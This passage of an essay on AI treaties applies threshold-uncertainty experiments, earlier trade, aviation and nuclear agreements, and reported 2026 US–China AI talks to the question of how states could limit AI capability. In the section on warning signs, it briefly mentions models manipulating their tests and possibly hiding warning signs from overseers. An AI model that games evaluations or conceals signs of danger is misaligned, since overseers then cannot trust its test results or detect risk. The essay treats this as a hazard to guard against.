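Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a shared fear of disaster makes penalties unnecessary when everyone knows where the danger begins. If one more step would bring disaster on the country that takes it, that prospect is enough to keep the country within the treaty.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for efforts to prevent a disaster. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip a student bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged how many chips they would buy, but the pledges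 weren't binding.

Eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the line could fall anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel chose the number afterwards, all ten groups suffered the disaster. These groups bought 77 chips on average, although their members had proposed a target of 166 and pledged about 16 each. Groups did no better when both the line and the loss were uncertain.

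The students' choices made sense. With the line at 150, a student whose group is about to buy exactly 150 chips would save €1 by skipping one but lose €15. If the line could be anywhere between 100 and 200, a group needs 200 chips to be safe. A student who skips one of those saves €1 but raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15. The student also loses the €0.05 that the chip would have paid, so skipping it leaves the student €0.80 better off. The other nine lose €0.20 each, or €1.80 in total. Every student has the same incentive to skip chips, so cooperation breaks down.

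So cooperation should survive a little uncertainty. If the line lies within a range of ten chips, skipping one chip saves €0.95 but raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50. Honesty is worthwhile up to a range of about 16 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of a chip. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with ten groups for each.

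| Where the line could be | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down roughly where the theory predicted. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping, while nobody escaped in the 140 to 160 condition. (The results for the first and last rows match the 2012 experiment so closely that they are probably from the same groups.)

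### A capability limit with an unknown danger point

The experiments suggest that governments could agree on how bad an AI disaster would be, and even on how much risk to accept, and still fail to limit capability because nobody knows which level is dangerous. A state that slightly exceeded a cautious limit would gain an immediate advantage, while everyone would share the small increase in risk.

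In theory, cooperation can survive a wider range when the potential loss is larger. If the students had stood to lose €150, honesty would have been in their interest with a range of up to 158 chips, so even the group facing a line between 100 and 200 could have cooperated. Governments that fear extinction may therefore keep to a limit despite great uncertainty, but many officials think extinction is very unlikely.

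Attitude to risk should matter in the same way. A student who gave danger three times the weight would behave as if the loss were €45, and would stay honest with a range of up to 47 chips. With a range of 30, that student would keep buying while a more tolerant one cut back. Most students in the 2012 experiment were averse to risk, but their aversion had no visible effect on what they bought. That doesn't contradict the theory, because the line was either known exactly or so uncertain that even tripling the weight would not have kept students honest. Nobody has tested the ranges in between with players who differ in their attitude to risk.

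Scientists could also try to find the line. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds to avoid a line somewhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned a narrower range. A range of $108 to $132 increased cooperation, though not reliably, and a range of $84 to $156 was too wide to help. AI researchers would probably find it hard to locate a danger point even that precisely.

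The analogy with AI isn't exact. The students' efforts added up, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one, while a single reckless developer might cause an AI disaster despite everyone else's restraint. But only a few countries can build frontier models, and their governments talk to each other for years rather than once. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that players cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when there is none.

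Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the natural consequences of failing to cooperate are too uncertain to deter countries, a treaty needs its own penalties. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it. MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, reduced oil pollution by setting equipment standards for tankers, which became more attractive to each country as more of the others adopted them. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out, or allow into their markets only models that had passed shared tests. Refusing to sell chips would put limited pressure on China, which is building its own chip industry.

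### Food, aircraft and reactors

Older treaties have had to accommodate countries that tolerate different risks. The World Trade Organization's food-safety agreement of 1995 lets each member choose its own level of protection (b in the formula), as long as it bases its rules on a scientific assessment of the risk (R).

The European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones was the first big test. In 1998 the organisation's appeal judges confirmed that Europe could aim for more protection than international standards provided, but found that it hadn't supported the ban with a proper risk assessment. Europe kept the ban anyway, and from 1999 the United States imposed punitive tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. In 2009 the two sides reached a compromise, and Europe let in more American beef from untreated cattle. Europe kept its stricter standard by accepting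 tariffs and then making a trade concession, much as the pessimistic state in the table pays the optimistic one.

Another case from 1998 dealt with pretended caution. Australia had banned fresh Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases. The judges said that a country could aim for zero risk, but they ruled against the ban because Australia was letting in bait fish and ornamental fish that were at least as likely to carry disease. A similar test for AI might be whether a government that blocks a foreign model as too dangerous allows equally capable models from its own companies.

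The demand for scientific evidence is harder to apply to AI. Members may restrict food provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, but they must look for more and review the restriction within a reasonable time. For AI disasters that have never happened, the evidence may stay insufficient for as long as the restriction is useful. The agreement also suits harms that a country can avoid by refusing an import. Europeans can avoid hormone-treated beef by keeping it out, but a country that bans an AI model capable of hacking can still be attacked by people using it abroad.

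Aviation treaties set minimum standards but let countries be stricter. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's aircraft certificates if the certifying country meets common standards, and a country that departs from a standard must notify the others. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model the next day, and the United States followed two days later. American regulators allowed it to fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023. China may have been more cautious, or it may have been using Boeing as leverage in a trade dispute.

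The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 is much looser. It requires members to have an independent regulator and submit reports for other members to criticise, but it sets no limit on the probability of an accident. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required owners to upgrade old reactors to prevent lasting contamination. Governments couldn't agree on it, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but France still runs reactors close to the German border, and an accident there could contaminate German land.

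Both systems began with shared engineering knowledge and later learned from accidents. Developers of frontier AI have less shared knowledge and less experience with accidents, so a common minimum would probably have to start with procedures, such as outside testing and incident reports, as the nuclear convention did.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The United States and China have the most to offer each other in an AI treaty, and so far they have agreed to talk. They held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Donald Trump in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said both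 sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version uses the term "AI".

In New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan contains no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

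Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Bessent announced a more substantial result. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. It is also unclear whether an officer who approves a thousand targets in an hour counts as involved. *Trump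 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

The two governments have used the same words differently before. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts of an earlier summit in May and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". It helps leaders who want to announce success, but an officer deciding whether a drone may fire needs to know which meaning applies.

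The incident channel could do more good than it seems. Neither government would have to accept more or less risk to use it, and it could stop one from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would also give both some of the same evidence about R. A third meeting since September is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The case for slowing down together

Some developers have asked for more. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI scaled back his company's development too, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on Americans "should justify recklessness". Amodei proposed action within companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. He also warned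 that Chinese companies might pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Wagman says it is fair to ask whether leading developers have commercial reasons for wanting everyone to slow down, though she came to believe their fear was genuine.

Supporters of a US–China limit on AI capability point out that neither country would benefit from AI that escapes human control or helps terrorists make a virus. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Wagman adds that the two governments only have to agree on which disasters to avoid, even if they disagree about privacy, censorship or the values AI should serve.

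This argument leaves out what each country would give up by joining. A shared danger makes the left side of the joining condition greater than zero for both countries, but each still has to compare it with that loss. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Bessent said in November that America's technological lead was its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Someone who believes this would expect a limit to sacrifice safety as well as profit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they see in AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

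A limit would also affect the two countries differently. If it froze capability at today's level, China would lose the chance to catch up with the United States. If it stopped only the most advanced models, American companies would have to wait while Chinese ones closed the gap. Asia Times (2026) reported before the September summit that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

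Parties may also disagree about who else should take part. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejects global rules. A two-country deal may still be easier to start with, and it could encourage other countries. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) mention in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* that many people interpreted a joint US–Chinese announcement on emissions as an attempt to spur less motivated countries to act.

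The arguments against limiting AI capability are strongest when nobody could verify the limit, and weaker when it covers a few specific activities that inspectors could check. They don't show that either country tolerates more catastrophic risk than the other. A government that is very afraid of AI can still refuse a limit because it believes its rival will cheat, or because it expects to win the race itself.

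### Four designs for different disagreements

A fixed limit is set in advance, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a model. Its great advantage is that everyone knows what counts as cheating. If crossing it brings a penalty, it can also replace the invisible line in the experiments with a visible one. But it suits parties whose beliefs and attitudes are already fairly close, because they all have to accept the same number. The limit also allows more dangerous models over time, as developers learn to get more ability out of the same computing power.

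Wagman prefers that parties share a set of warning signs and agree on how to respond to them. The signs could include a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, or a sudden growth in a developer's use of chips. When the signs show that a dangerous ability is arriving faster than safeguards, the parties would slow or stop specified work.

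This design works especially well when states disagree about probability, because an optimistic state thinks the limit is less likely to take effect. Suppose the pessimistic and optimistic states from the start of this section consider a treaty that imposes the limit only if a warning sign appears and gives three-quarters of the protection of a permanent limit. The pessimistic state puts the probability of a sign at 60 per cent, and the optimistic state at 10 per cent.

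Pessimistic state: 0.75 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = +9

Optimistic state: 0.75 × 8 − 0.1 × 12 = +4.8

Both states sign this treaty, although the optimistic one refused the permanent limit. Their agreement is genuine, because both would still sign if either persuaded the other to share its beliefs. The results would be +9 and +22.8 if both held the pessimistic state's beliefs, and +2 and +4.8 if both held the optimistic state's. Frequent warning signs would make the treaty more burdensome, but would also mean there was more danger to avoid.

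Such a treaty is most vulnerable when a warning sign appears. A government that expected never to stop might then dispute the measurement, so the parties should agree beforehand on who measures the sign and exactly what must stop. A model that manipulates its tests might also hide the sign. And a vague signal that comes halfway through may not change what people do, as the experiment with early warnings showed.

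National opt-ups let countries set stricter rules than a common minimum, as in aviation and food safety. Like a common floor for risk limits, they handle differences in acceptable risk well only when the harm stays where people use the model. A rule like the one in the salmon case can discourage countries from using safety as an excuse to protect their own companies.

Benefit sharing is meant to persuade states that refuse a treaty because they would give up too much or gain too little. Countries that agree not to build the most powerful models might receive access to them, cheap computing power or a share of the profits. Money can also compensate a state for a difference in b, as it does in the table. However, sharing a model gives more people the chance to misuse it, so providing access through a supervised service would usually be safer than handing over the weights.

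| Design | Disagreement it handles best | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Doubt about what counts as cheating | Parties that want very different limits |
| Warning signs with agreed responses | How likely disaster is | Disputes over whether a sign has appeared |
| National opt-ups | How much local risk to accept | Harm that crosses borders |
| Benefit sharing | How much each party gives up | Fear that a rival will cheat |

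None of these designs creates trust, so each needs inspections or some other way to find out what a rival is doing. Governments can also combine these designs. The Montreal Protocol set fixed limits, gave developing countries ten extra years to meet them, and later added a fund to help pay for the change. Countries gave up little by joining, because chemical companies could sell substitutes that did the same job without harming the ozone layer. Under an AI treaty, however, a country that gives up a more capable model may have nothing equally useful to replace it.
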